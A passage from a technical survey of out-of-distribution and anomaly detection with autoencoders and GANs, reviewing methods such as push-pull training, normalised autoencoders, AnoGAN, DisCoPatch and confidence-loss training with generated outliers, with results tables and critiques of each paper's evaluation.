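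Yamaç and colleagues returned to the MNIST test with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and the other seven as outliers. The digit 8 had a large reconstruction error, as an outlier should, but the digit 1 had a small one. They attribute the small error to 1 lying in the join of the normal digits but outside their union.

### Push-pull training

Their remedy trains the network on damaged copies of ID inputs. For an input $s$, a damaged copy $\tilde{s}$ and the network's output $\hat{s}$ for that copy, the added loss is

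$$d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\big(0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the damaged one. If the damage moved the input by 2 units and $\alpha = 1$, the network pays a penalty unless its output is at least 2 units from the damaged copy. With $\alpha = 0$ the push disappears, leaving a denoising autoencoder. Yamaç and colleagues also add a second stage, which freezes the first network and trains another autoencoder on its codes in the same way.

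| Model, with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Code of two numbers | 86.6% |
| Code of nine numbers | 89.3% |
| Nine numbers, push-pull | 89.7% |
| Nine numbers, push-pull, second stage | 90.9% |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 92.8% |
| The same with a sparsity penalty and masking | 92.9% |

Push-pull alone added only 0.4 points. The longer code added 2.7, which suggests that two numbers were too few to represent three digits well. The second stage behaved as expected from the geometry. It reconstructed 1s with a large error, turning most of them into something like a 7. Its error on 8s was small because the first stage had already replaced them with something close to a 5.

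Push-pull made much more difference in a test with photographs. The networks trained on sharp, clean images and had to flag blur, noise, rain and underwater scenes. Over 16 settings, the average AUROC was 50.4% for a plain autoencoder, 45.2% for a VAE, 92.9% with push-pull and 94.1% with the second stage. The VAE reconstructed heavily blurred photographs more accurately than sharp ones because it had trouble with fine detail, which blur removes. The training damage included artificial blur and noise, which makes those parts of the test easier. It included no rain or underwater scenes, but push-pull still scored 94.6% on rain and 96.7% on underwater scenes. Push-pull also made copies of clean images less accurate, lowering their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of accuracy, from 63 to 43 decibels.

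On CIFAR-10, with one class at a time treated as normal, push-pull reached 71.3% and the second stage 71.7%, against 69.6% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Strictly speaking, these results involve outlier exposure, because Yamaç and colleagues followed an earlier protocol that uses real anomalies to choose which version of the trained network to keep. Their guarantee covers only the kinds of damage included in training.

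### Raising the error on generated samples

Simple noise may be a poor way to damage images. In *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*, Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) trained a VAE to give "negative" samples codes far from those of ID inputs. Noisy copies of ID images generalised badly as negatives, and the researchers attributed this to the encoder learning to spot the noise too easily. Images generated by the VAE worked better, once extra training had made them harder to distinguish from real ones.

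With photographs of clothing as ID and MNIST as OOD, these generated negatives raised the AUROC of a code-based score from 61% to 88%. With a likelihood score and a different model of pixel noise, they lowered the AUROC from 98% to 80%. Csiszárik and colleagues also used this pair of datasets to decide how far to push the negatives, so even the 88% may be optimistic.

The normalised autoencoder looks for the particular outliers that the network currently reconstructs well. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, turn the reconstruction error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

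$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega} \exp(-\ell(x)/T)$$

The constant $\Omega$ makes the density integrate to one, and $T$ sets how sharply it falls as the error rises. Each training step lowers the error on real data and raises it on samples drawn from $p$. An outlier that the network reconstructs well has a high density by definition, so it should eventually appear among the samples, and training then raises its error. At convergence, the density matches that of the data.

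| ID data | OOD data | Autoencoder AUROC | Normalised autoencoder AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine MNIST digits | Remaining digit (average of ten) | 67.7% | 95.5% |
| MNIST without 1 | Digit 1 | 13.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 17.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain, uniform images | 0.6% | 96.3% |

These are large improvements, especially for outliers that the plain autoencoder ranked as more normal than the ID data. Scoring a test input still takes one reconstruction, but training takes more computation because every step needs a chain of small random moves to produce samples. Yoon and colleagues start each chain from a decoder output that the network reconstructs well. When they used two standard starting methods instead, the average AUROC on held-out digits was about 68%, no better than the plain autoencoder. The method is also sensitive to pretraining. With 9 as the outlier and a shortened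 training run, the AUROC was 94.5% with 50 rounds of ordinary autoencoder training beforehand and 55.2% without them. Yoon and colleagues also used some outliers to choose settings (uniform images for MNIST and padded MNIST digits for CIFAR-10).

The samples don't need to look especially realistic. On photographs of faces, the normalised autoencoder had a Fréchet inception distance of 94, against 48 for a VAE. (This measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.) Detection depends on whether the samples reach the outliers that the network reconstructs well, because training doesn't raise the error on outliers that the sampler misses.

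### Identity mapping and the size of the code

Several papers attribute the reconstruction of unseen inputs to a learned identity mapping, in which the network passes every input through unchanged. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that a short enough code makes this impossible. They consider a code of $d$ numbers between two layers of $D$ numbers each, with linear connections. They count equations and unknowns, and conclude that the network can't learn the identity if $d < D/2$. In fact, $d < D$ is enough, because a product of matrices that passes through $d$ numbers has rank at most $d$, while the identity has rank $D$.

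The reply is correct, but it only rules out copying *every* input. The autoencoder for the line $y = x$ compresses two dimensions to one and still copies infinitely many distant points. Bouman and Heskes found their MNIST failures in an autoencoder whose code has two numbers. Yoon and colleagues show an autoencoder trained on digits that hasn't learned the identity, since it fails to copy an image of a shirt, but still copies blank images, letters from other alphabets and fragments of digits.

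Cai and colleagues accept that a network with a short code can still reconstruct anomalies. They think the code should carry just enough information to describe normal data. They trained on healthy images only and tested different code sizes on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021).

| Numbers in the code | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
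|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5% | 48.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 52.5% | **87.1%** | 82.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 85.9% | **82.6%** |
| 4 | **72.9%** | **61.3%** | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 59.4% | 36.6% | 72.8% |

AUROC falls on both sides of the best code size, which is consistent with the explanation that both too much and too little capacity hurt detection. Shortening the code adds no computation at run time, but no single size suits all four datasets. A code of four numbers gave the best result on the X-rays but lost 16 points on the Brain Tumor scans. The best sizes were also chosen from the test results, so a builder without labelled anomalies couldn't find them this way.

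### Shared features and memory modules

Another explanation is that ID and OOD images consist of the same small parts. A network that has learned to draw edges and strokes can combine them into objects it has never seen. Yoon and colleagues note that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, and that 1, 4, 7 and 9 were the hardest digits for a plain autoencoder to detect as OOD. This explanation gives the geometric account a concrete form, since new combinations of familiar parts are a kind of mixture. Shared parts also help explain why an autoencoder trained on the varied photographs in CIFAR-10 reconstructs the simpler images in SVHN so well.

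Memory modules are meant to stop the network from combining parts freely. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) places a table of learned codes between the encoder and the decoder. The module compares the encoder's output $z$ with each stored code $m_i$, converts the similarities into weights $w_i$ that sum to one, sets the small weights to zero, and rescales the rest. The decoder then receives the weighted sum $\hat{z} = \sum_i w_i m_i$ instead of $z$. Dropping small weights matters because a sum of many stored codes could still describe an outlier. When Gong and colleagues trained the network on 5s and gave it a 9, it produced a 5 of a similar shape.

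When each class in turn was treated as normal, adding the memory raised the average AUROC from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST and from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10. On one set of surveillance videos, the AUROC rose from 91.7% to 94.1%. Processing a frame took about 0.026 seconds with or without the memory.

However, a small memory also limits how well the network can copy new ID inputs, as Yoon and colleagues point out. Cai and colleagues' comparison supports this on some data. With a code of 16 numbers, adding a memory raised the AUROC on RSNA from 67.5% to 69.6%, but shrinking the code to four numbers, with no memory, worked better. On BraTS2021, adding a memory lowered the AUROC from 82.6% to 63.9%.

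### Smaller activations

Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, points to the size of the input. If an autoencoder has no constant terms, an input of all zeros comes back as all zeros, with no error at all. More generally, as long as the same ReLU units stay on, the network computes $\hat{x} = \Gamma x + B$ for some matrix $\Gamma$ and vector $B$, so

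$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \lVert I - \Gamma \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert + \lVert B \rVert$$

Inputs with small values tend to have small errors. This matters most for a detector that reconstructs a classifier's internal features instead of the image, because unfamiliar images tend to produce features with smaller values. Zhou corrects for this by dividing the error by the magnitude of the feature vector. An error of 2 on a vector of magnitude 10 becomes 0.2, and an error of 1 on a vector of magnitude 2 becomes 0.5, so the second error is now the larger one.

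With CIFAR-100 as ID and crops from Tiny ImageNet as OOD, an existing autoencoder detector that reconstructs images had an AUROC of 89.2%. Reconstructing classifier features instead reduced it to 36.7%, and dividing by the length raised it to 98.6%. These results strongly support Zhou's explanation for features, but the explanation is incomplete because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the error. The vector (100, 100), for example, is very long but has no error. For raw pixels, the explanation might account for part of the trouble with the digit 1, which has little ink and so a short pixel vector, but Zhou's experiments did not cover digits.

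Zhou's full method, layerwise semantic reconstruction, uses two decoders. One recovers the classifier's features from its class scores, and the other recovers the class scores from the softmax probabilities, so neither has to undo the whole encoding. The final score combines the two relative errors with the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide-ResNet classifier, the method's AUROC was 97.9% to 99.4% on five OOD datasets. It was less competitive with a DenseNet. With CIFAR-10 as ID and resized scene photographs as OOD, it reached 97.2%, while two other methods exceeded 99%.

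The method needs a classifier, and therefore class labels, and it works best when the classifier is extremely confident on ID images. Zhou therefore trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. That lowered the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 78% to 77% and the DenseNet's from 77% to 72%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method does not harm classification accuracy.

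## How does a GAN score a test input?

A detector that uses a GAN's generator as its reference for normal data searches for the latent code whose generated image is closest to the test input, a process called GAN inversion. The discriminator can also supply features for comparing the two images, or score the input directly.

### AnoGAN

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, built the first detector of this kind, AnoGAN, to find signs of disease in scans of the retina. It works as follows:

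1. Train a GAN on normal images only.
2. For a test image $x$, draw a random code $z$ and generate the image $G(z)$. Adjust $z$ by gradient descent to make $G(z)$ more like $x$, and repeat this for 500 steps without changing either network.
3. Use the difference that remains as the OOD score.

The search and the score use the same formula:

$$A(x) = (1-\lambda)\sum |x - G(z)| + \lambda \sum |f(x) - f(G(z))|$$

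The first sum is the difference in pixels. The second is the difference in features, where $f$ is the activations of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. Schlegl and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 after experiments on a dataset of faces, so they didn't need images of diseased retinas to choose it. If the pixel difference is 50 and the feature difference is 20, the score is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47. Subtracting one image from the other also shows where the anomaly is.

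They trained the GAN on a million small patches from 270 scans of healthy retinas. The test used 8,192 patches from 20 further scans, ten healthy and ten with fluid in the retina. A patch counted as anomalous if experts had marked at least one of its pixels as fluid.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| AnoGAN | 89% |
| AnoGAN with the discriminator's output in place of its features | 88% |
| Autoencoder trained against a discriminator | 73% |
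| Discriminator's output for the test image, with no search | 72% |

The autoencoder reproduced anomalies too well, which is the fault described in the previous section. AnoGAN relied mostly on the pixel difference to detect anomalies, and Schlegl and colleagues call the improvement from the discriminator's features slight. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error on the test data, AnoGAN flagged 73% of the patches with fluid and 11% of the others. Some of the flags in the second group may have been correct, because the experts had marked only fluid and AnoGAN also highlighted small bright lesions.

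### Replacing the search with an encoder

The search is slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* (2023) reports 5 to 30 seconds per input on a CPU, compared with under 2 milliseconds for detectors with an encoder, which needs only a single pass.

*Efficient GAN-Based Anomaly Detection* (Zenati, Foo and colleagues, 2018) trains the encoder $E$ together with the GAN. It uses a bidirectional GAN, in which the discriminator receives pairs instead of single images. A pair is either a real image with its code, $(x, E(x))$, or a generated image with the code that produced it, $(G(z), z)$. In theory, the two kinds of pair become indistinguishable only when the encoder exactly reverses the generator. The score has the same form as AnoGAN's, with $G(E(x))$ in place of the image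 found by the search. Scoring a batch of MNIST digits took about 8 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for AnoGAN.

On records of network traffic, the bidirectional GAN reached an F1 of 0.937, level with the best earlier method. Zenati and colleagues give AnoGAN's F1 as 0.887, which must be a mistake, because F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall and they report only 0.879 and 0.830 for those.

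In *f-AnoGAN* (2019), Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues first train a Wasserstein GAN, a variant with more stable training, then freeze it and train an encoder for it. The score again combines the pixel difference with the difference in discriminator features, and f-AnoGAN outperformed the alternatives they tested on retinal scans. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) also trains the encoder last, and normalises the encoder's output to mean 0 and variance 1 to match the codes used to train the generator.

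Training rarely reaches the theoretical optimum, so an encoder can fail even on a normal image $x$, and the reconstruction $G(E(x))$ may look quite different from $x$. Zenati, Romain and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection*, therefore added two more discriminators to the bidirectional GAN. One compares images with their reconstructions, and the other does the same for codes. They tested this detector, ALAD, by treating one of ten classes at a time as normal and the other nine as outliers.

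| Method | SVHN AUROC | CIFAR-10 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 51.6% | 60.3% |
| AnoGAN | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| ALAD | 57.5% | 60.7% |

Both GANs performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where they only matched an isolation forest. An isolation forest has no neural network and counts how many random splits of the data it takes to separate one example from the rest. Faster scoring made the method more practical, but AnoGAN's success on retinal patches did not carry over to varied photographs. *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection* (2019) reports that a later combination of a GAN and an autoencoder was faster and more accurate than the bidirectional GAN.

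### Three ways the score can go wrong

Schlegl and colleagues point out that a normal image gets a pixel difference of zero only if the generator and the search are both perfect. If the search stops at the code $\hat{z}$, the pixel difference has two parts:

$$\lVert x - G(\hat{z}) \rVert_1 = \underbrace{\min_z \lVert x - G(z) \rVert_1}_{\text{distance to the closest possible image}} + \underbrace{\lVert x - G(\hat{z}) \rVert_1 - \min_z \lVert x - G(z) \rVert_1}_{\text{extra distance left by the search}}$$

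If the generator never learned to produce some kind of normal image, even its closest output will be far from a test input of that kind, and the detector will raise a false alarm. Raising the threshold to prevent these alarms lets more outliers through. Looking at samples won't reliably reveal the problem, because a viewer can't easily notice which kinds of image are missing. In a test of f-AnoGAN, two retina experts couldn't tell generated images from real ones, which is good evidence that the generated images were realistic, but not that they covered every kind of normal image.

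**The search can fail.** Gradient descent starts from a random code and can get stuck at a poor match, where every small step makes it worse. It can also run out of steps before finding a good match. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* describes a trade-off between precision and the number of steps, which require a lot of computation. Starting from several random codes would help, but it would take several times as much computation.

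A better search doesn't necessarily improve detection. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection using Gaussian Priors and Nonlinear Anomaly Scores* used an encoder's code as the starting point for a further search. This often improved the reconstructions a lot, but it improved those of anomalies too, and detection stayed about the same or got slightly worse. The paper didn't readjust the scoring for the refined codes because that would have taken too much computation, so the comparison may be slightly biased against the search.

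If the generator can also produce the outlier, the distance from the outlier to the closest image it can generate is small, and the detector misses it. When Zenati and colleagues trained ALAD on automobiles, it reconstructed trucks and ships fairly well, although the results also looked like cars. When the normal class was the digit 3 in SVHN, ALAD had trouble with similar digits such as 2 and 5.

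AnoGAN's feature difference does not help detect an outlier that the generator can copy exactly. If $G(z) = x$, the two images also have identical features, so the whole score is zero.

The search can also make this problem worse by using codes that never occurred in training. In the earlier example of data on the line $y = x$, suppose the generator is $G(z) = (z, z)$ and its training codes lay between 1 and 3. An unrestricted search will find $z = 100$ and reproduce the outlier (100, 100) perfectly. AnoGAN's formula has no term to keep $z$ within its usual range.

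Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SR-OOD*, accept that a search can find a code that makes a GAN reproduce an OOD image, but they dismiss the case as artificial because the code would be unlike those used for ordinary samples. That may be fair for their method, which uses an encoder, but AnoGAN runs this kind of search on every input. Restricting the search to typical codes would help, for the same reason that Denouden and colleagues added a distance between codes to the autoencoder's score.

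### What the discriminator learns

The discriminator learns to separate real data from the generator's samples, not from everything else, so its output can be a poor score for outliers, although using it would be simpler than the search. The best discriminator's output, $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so it can be high even when both are tiny. For example, if an outlier has a density of $10^{-12}$ under the real data and $10^{-15}$ under the generator, the best discriminator gives it a 99.9% probability of being real. An actual discriminator has probably never trained on anything like this outlier, so its output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

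A better generator doesn't fix this, because with a perfect generator, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. Zenati and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the output of ALAD's reconstruction discriminator as a score. When they tried it, the AUROC was 50.4% on SVHN and 54.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.5% and 60.7% for features from the same network. The features can still be useful because they describe the image in more detail than a single number does.

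The more closely a generator's samples match the real data, the better the generator works as a reference, but the less information the discriminator's output contains.

### DisCoPatch

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that keeps only the discriminator. The discriminator is trained to separate patches of real photographs from a VAE's reconstructions of real patches and from new patches the VAE generates from random codes. VAE reconstructions tend to lack fine detail, while images from adversarial training often have unnatural fine detail. Caetano and colleagues expect the discriminator to learn both faults and so to recognise images with too little or too much detail. The VAE is also trained to fool the discriminator, so its patches should become more realistic during training.

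The other main ingredient is batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each feature inside the network and divides by a standard deviation. A network normally uses averages stored during training for this when it processes test images. DisCoPatch uses the mean and standard deviation of the current test batch instead. Caetano and colleagues compared the two options on whole photographs, with ImageNet as ID:

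| Source of the mean and standard deviation | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training averages | 38.4% | 34.5% |
| Test batch of 1 image | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| Test batch of 16 images | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| Test batch of 256 images | 100.0% | 98.1% |

The discriminator did worse than chance with the stored averages, which fits the argument that spotting fakes is a different task from detecting OOD images. The near-perfect results for large batches are misleading because every batch contained only ID images or only OOD images, and a detector in use couldn't sort its inputs this way.

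DisCoPatch avoids this by making each batch from 64 random patches of a single image, so the patches are all ID or all OOD. It normalises them together and averages the discriminator's outputs. The table compares DisCoPatch with three detectors that use features from large pretrained networks. In the last column, the OOD images are ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

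| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Corrupted images AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisCoPatch | 95.1% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| RankFeat | 89.7% | 94.5% | 91.3% |
| NNGuide (RegNet) | 89.2% | 97.8% | 78.5% |
| MOODv2 | 88.9% | 97.1% | 70.5% |

These are strong results for a detector that needs no class labels and takes about 1.6 milliseconds per image, against 19 for MOODv2. (The figure for corrupted images in the paper's abstract is 95.5%, and the difference is not explained.) The comparison on corrupted images is less fair, because most OOD methods are designed to detect new classes, not damaged photographs of known ones. DisCoPatch reached an AUROC of 91.4% even on the mildest change in brightness, and someone whose classifier works well on slightly brighter photographs would consider many of these detections false alarms. Its weakest result was on JPEG compression, at 81.8%. On NINCO,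 one of the two near-OOD datasets, it had a slightly higher AUROC than NNGuide but a worse FPR95, 39.0% against 28.9%.

Caetano and colleagues say that the quality of the generated samples becomes "less critical" in their design because the discriminator and the VAE train together. Their results show that a detector can work well with a VAE, a type of model known for blurry images, so photorealistic fakes aren't necessary. But they didn't test the effect of varying the quality of the fakes while keeping everything else the same. Instead, they compared types of normalisation and numbers of patches. Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation, which doesn't use batch statistics, lowered the AUROC by 10 to 19 points, so much of the detector's performance depends on those statistics.

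Caetano and colleagues also argue that more realistic fakes tighten the boundary around the in-distribution data, which would mean sample quality does matter. They leave tests with better generators, including diffusion models, to future work.

### Repairing a damaged image

Removing part of the input also keeps a network from copying it. The network must fill the gap using what it learned from ID data, so the completed image should differ more from the original for an outlier than for an ID image.

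Sun and colleagues' method, SR-OOD, damages an image by lowering its resolution or blacking out a rectangle. An encoder then finds a code for the damaged image, and the method mixes this code with the average code, which should alter outliers more than ID images. StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic samples, generates the repaired image from the mixed code. The score is the difference between the original and repaired images in the features of a pretrained image network. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID.

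| OOD data | No damage | Blacked-out rectangle | Lower resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 70.0% | 86.4% | 94.6% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 74.8% | 74.3% | 96.0% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 77.9% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Textures | 74.6% | 75.9% | 92.7% |

Lowering the resolution helped on every dataset, while blacking out a rectangle made a real difference only on SVHN. The choice of distance mattered even more. With lowered resolution and SVHN as OOD, a plain pixel distance gave an AUROC of 26.9%, far below chance. Much of the method's performance therefore comes from the pretrained features, which carry information from outside the ID data. Sun and colleagues also needed some outliers, because they chose the strength of the damage by its AUROC on a validation set.

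How much damaging the images helps also depends on the ID data. When the ID data were pictures of Pokémon, plain reconstruction already scored between 98.8% and 100%, and damaging the images did not consistently improve the results. When the ID data were faces and the OOD data were the same faces upside down, lowering the resolution reduced the AUROC from 95.9% to 90.2%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that outliers close in meaning to the ID data remain difficult to detect.

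MoodCat, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022), makes the comparison of meanings more explicit by using a classifier's prediction. It hides between 10% and 30% of the image and gives the rest to a generator, together with the predicted class. If a classifier for road signs labels a car "stop", the generator is meant to produce a stop sign, and the result looks nothing like the car. For a real stop sign, the generated image should be close to the original.

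A second network compares the two images. Yang, Gao and Xu train it without real outliers, by pairing ID images with versions generated under the correct label or a wrong one. This resembles C2AE's training with wrong labels, but MoodCat needs only one pass through the generator, for the predicted class, whereas C2AE tries every class.

With CIFAR-10 as ID, MoodCat had an average AUROC of 91.4% over six OOD datasets, compared with 83.8% for a detector based on the classifier's scores. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the six, it reached 89.9%. The label matters far more than the masking. Removing the label from the generator reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 89.6% to 63.6%, while training and testing without masks lowered it by only about one point. The trained comparison network is also important, since replacing it with a standard measure of visual similarity gave an AUROC of only 73.9%.

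MoodCat scored 89.5% in open-set tests with six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown. Yang, Gao and Xu list C2AE at 71.1%, a figure they took from a later paper, but Oza and Patel, who introduced C2AE, reported 89.5% on the same kind of split. If Oza and Patel's figure is right, MoodCat has no advantage over C2AE on this test.

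## How does a GAN make outliers for a classifier to train on?

In Lee and colleagues' method, the generator learns to make images that resemble the ID data but receive low-confidence predictions from the classifier. The classifier trains on these images as outliers, alongside the real ID images. Later designs change where the generated outliers lie or what the classifier learns from them.

### A penalty for confidence

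Ordinary training reduces the classification error on ID images and does nothing to limit the classifier's confidence elsewhere. Lee and colleagues add a term for outliers and call the result the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\Vert\, P_\theta(y \mid x))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, and the first term is the usual classification loss. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the classifier's output on an outlier is from the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$, which gives every class the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets how much this term counts in the total loss.

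For example, if there are two classes and the classifier outputs (0.9, 0.1) for an outlier, the penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

The penalty is 1.61 for an output of (0.99, 0.01) and zero for (0.5, 0.5). Training therefore lowers the classifier's top probability on outliers, which makes the maximum softmax probability a better OOD score.

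### Why nearby outliers should help

Lee and colleagues argue that the training outliers should lie close to the ID data, and they illustrate this with points in a square that runs from −50 to 50 in each direction. The ID data are two classes, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution. A classifier trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole square was still overconfident in areas near the two classes. A classifier trained with 100 outliers from a smaller square, running from −20 to 20, was confident only on the classes. Its confidence was low even outside the smaller square, where it had trained on no outliers.

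The large square has 6.25 times the area of the small one, so filling it equally densely would take 625 outliers instead of 100. In ten dimensions, the same 2.5-fold increase in width would multiply the number by about 9,500, and even a small 32×32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. Nobody can fill such a space with outliers, so the method relies on the classifier's low confidence near the data extending to points farther away.

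The outliers also need to surround the data. Lee and colleagues tested the confidence loss with real outliers, setting the threshold to accept 95% of ID images. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as the training outliers, the classifier detected at least 99.9% of the images in every OOD dataset, including two collections of photographs it had not trained on. When they swapped the two datasets, it detected 99.8% of SVHN images, but the share of LSUN scenes it detected fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that SVHN's house numbers do not cover the other kinds of outlier in the test.

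### Training the generator and the classifier together

An ordinary GAN tries to reproduce the ID data, but accurate copies would be harmful as training outliers. Lee and colleagues therefore add the confidence penalty to the GAN's objective:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\Vert\, P_\theta(y \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

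Here $P_G$ is the distribution of generated images. The last two terms are the ordinary GAN objective, which pulls these images towards the ID data. The first term is large when the classifier is confident about a generated image, so it pushes the generator away from the middle of each class. Lee and colleagues expect the two effects to balance at the edge of the data, where ID images are rare.

This objective uses the classifier's confidence as a substitute for the density of the ID data. Lee and colleagues chose it because a separate density model can take a lot of computation to train. The substitute is imperfect because a classifier also has low confidence on images between two classes. An image halfway between a 4 and a 9 could satisfy both parts of the objective, so the generator might produce mostly such images and few at the outer edge of the data.

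The joint objective adds the classification loss:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U} \,\Vert\, P_\theta(y \mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The generator and the classifier both reduce the KL term, the generator by changing its images and the classifier by becoming less sure about them. Each round of training has three updates:

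1. The discriminator learns to separate ID images from generated ones.
2. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator rates as more real and the classifier is less sure about.
3. The classifier trains on labelled ID images and on newly generated images, for which the target is the uniform distribution.

The usual difficulties of GAN training apply to this algorithm. Lee and colleagues say it is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective, but the discriminator's update raises the objective.

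### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table gives the share of OOD images that the MSP score detected while accepting 95% of ID images. The classifier was a 13-layer VGGNet.

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | With generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% |
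| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% |

Detection improved on every pair, while classification accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 93.8% on SVHN. However, only the SVHN detector is good enough to be useful. The CIFAR-10 detector still misses three fifths of the LSUN scenes and three quarters of the house numbers.

These percentages are probably a better guide than the paper's AUROC figures. With CIFAR-10 as ID and LSUN as OOD, the AUROC rose from 40.7% to 75.1%. The baseline's 40.7% is below chance, even though the baseline caught 14.0% of the outliers at this threshold and guessing would catch only 5%. Many images may have tied with a confidence of almost exactly 1, which can distort the AUROC.

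Lee and colleagues also trained classifiers on images from an ordinary GAN. This often improved detection, though never as much as training on images from the modified GAN. They attribute the improvement to the ordinary GAN copying the data imperfectly, which accidentally produces a few images near the edge of the data. If so, an ordinary GAN that copied the data better would be a worse source of outliers.

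The tuning on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, described earlier, weakens the claim that the method needs no outliers. Lee and colleagues also tried $\beta = 0$, which removes the outlier term, so the tuning could drop that term if it didn't help, and they report the best test result for each method. The results therefore show how well the method works for someone who already has examples of the outliers they want to detect. It could do much worse on unknown outliers.

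### Gaps in the boundary

Lee and colleagues also show their generator on two Gaussian classes in a plane, where the generated points follow the edge of the data. But Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the classifier in this demonstration had already trained on nearby outliers. It was already unsure about points in that region, so the generator only had to find the region, and someone who already had such outliers would not need a generator.

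Vernekar and colleagues then trained the GAN and the classifier together from scratch. Even after a lot of tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but lacked variety and missed much of the boundary. The generator's loss doesn't require it to cover the whole boundary, because a cluster of points along one part can satisfy both terms. Vernekar and colleagues argue that since this happens in two dimensions, it is likely to be worse with images.

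Lee and colleagues tried to make the generated images more varied by adding a "pull-away" penalty for images that are too similar to each other. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the penalty raised the detection rate for LSUN scenes from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered the rate for house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%. They left the penalty optional.

### High confidence far from the data

Even training on outliers that cover the whole boundary may not keep a classifier's confidence low far from the data. As explained for autoencoders, a ReLU network becomes linear there. Suppose that at distance $t$ along some line, a classifier's scores for two classes are $0.1t$ and 0. Its top probability is 52% at $t = 1$ but 99.995% at $t = 100$. As $t$ grows, confidence approaches 100% unless two or more classes tie for the fastest-growing score, and training on nearby outliers does not enforce a tie.

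Pixel values have a fixed range, so images can't be infinitely far from the data. Vernekar and colleagues therefore looked for overconfidence at moderate distances. They centred two classes at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) and placed training outliers close around them. The classifier was highly confident at many other points in a square from −50 to 50 on both axes.

This contradicts Lee and colleagues' result in a square of the same size, probably because their outliers filled a smaller square around the data, while Vernekar and colleagues' outliers stayed close to each class. Low confidence seems to spread outwards from some arrangements of outliers but not from others.

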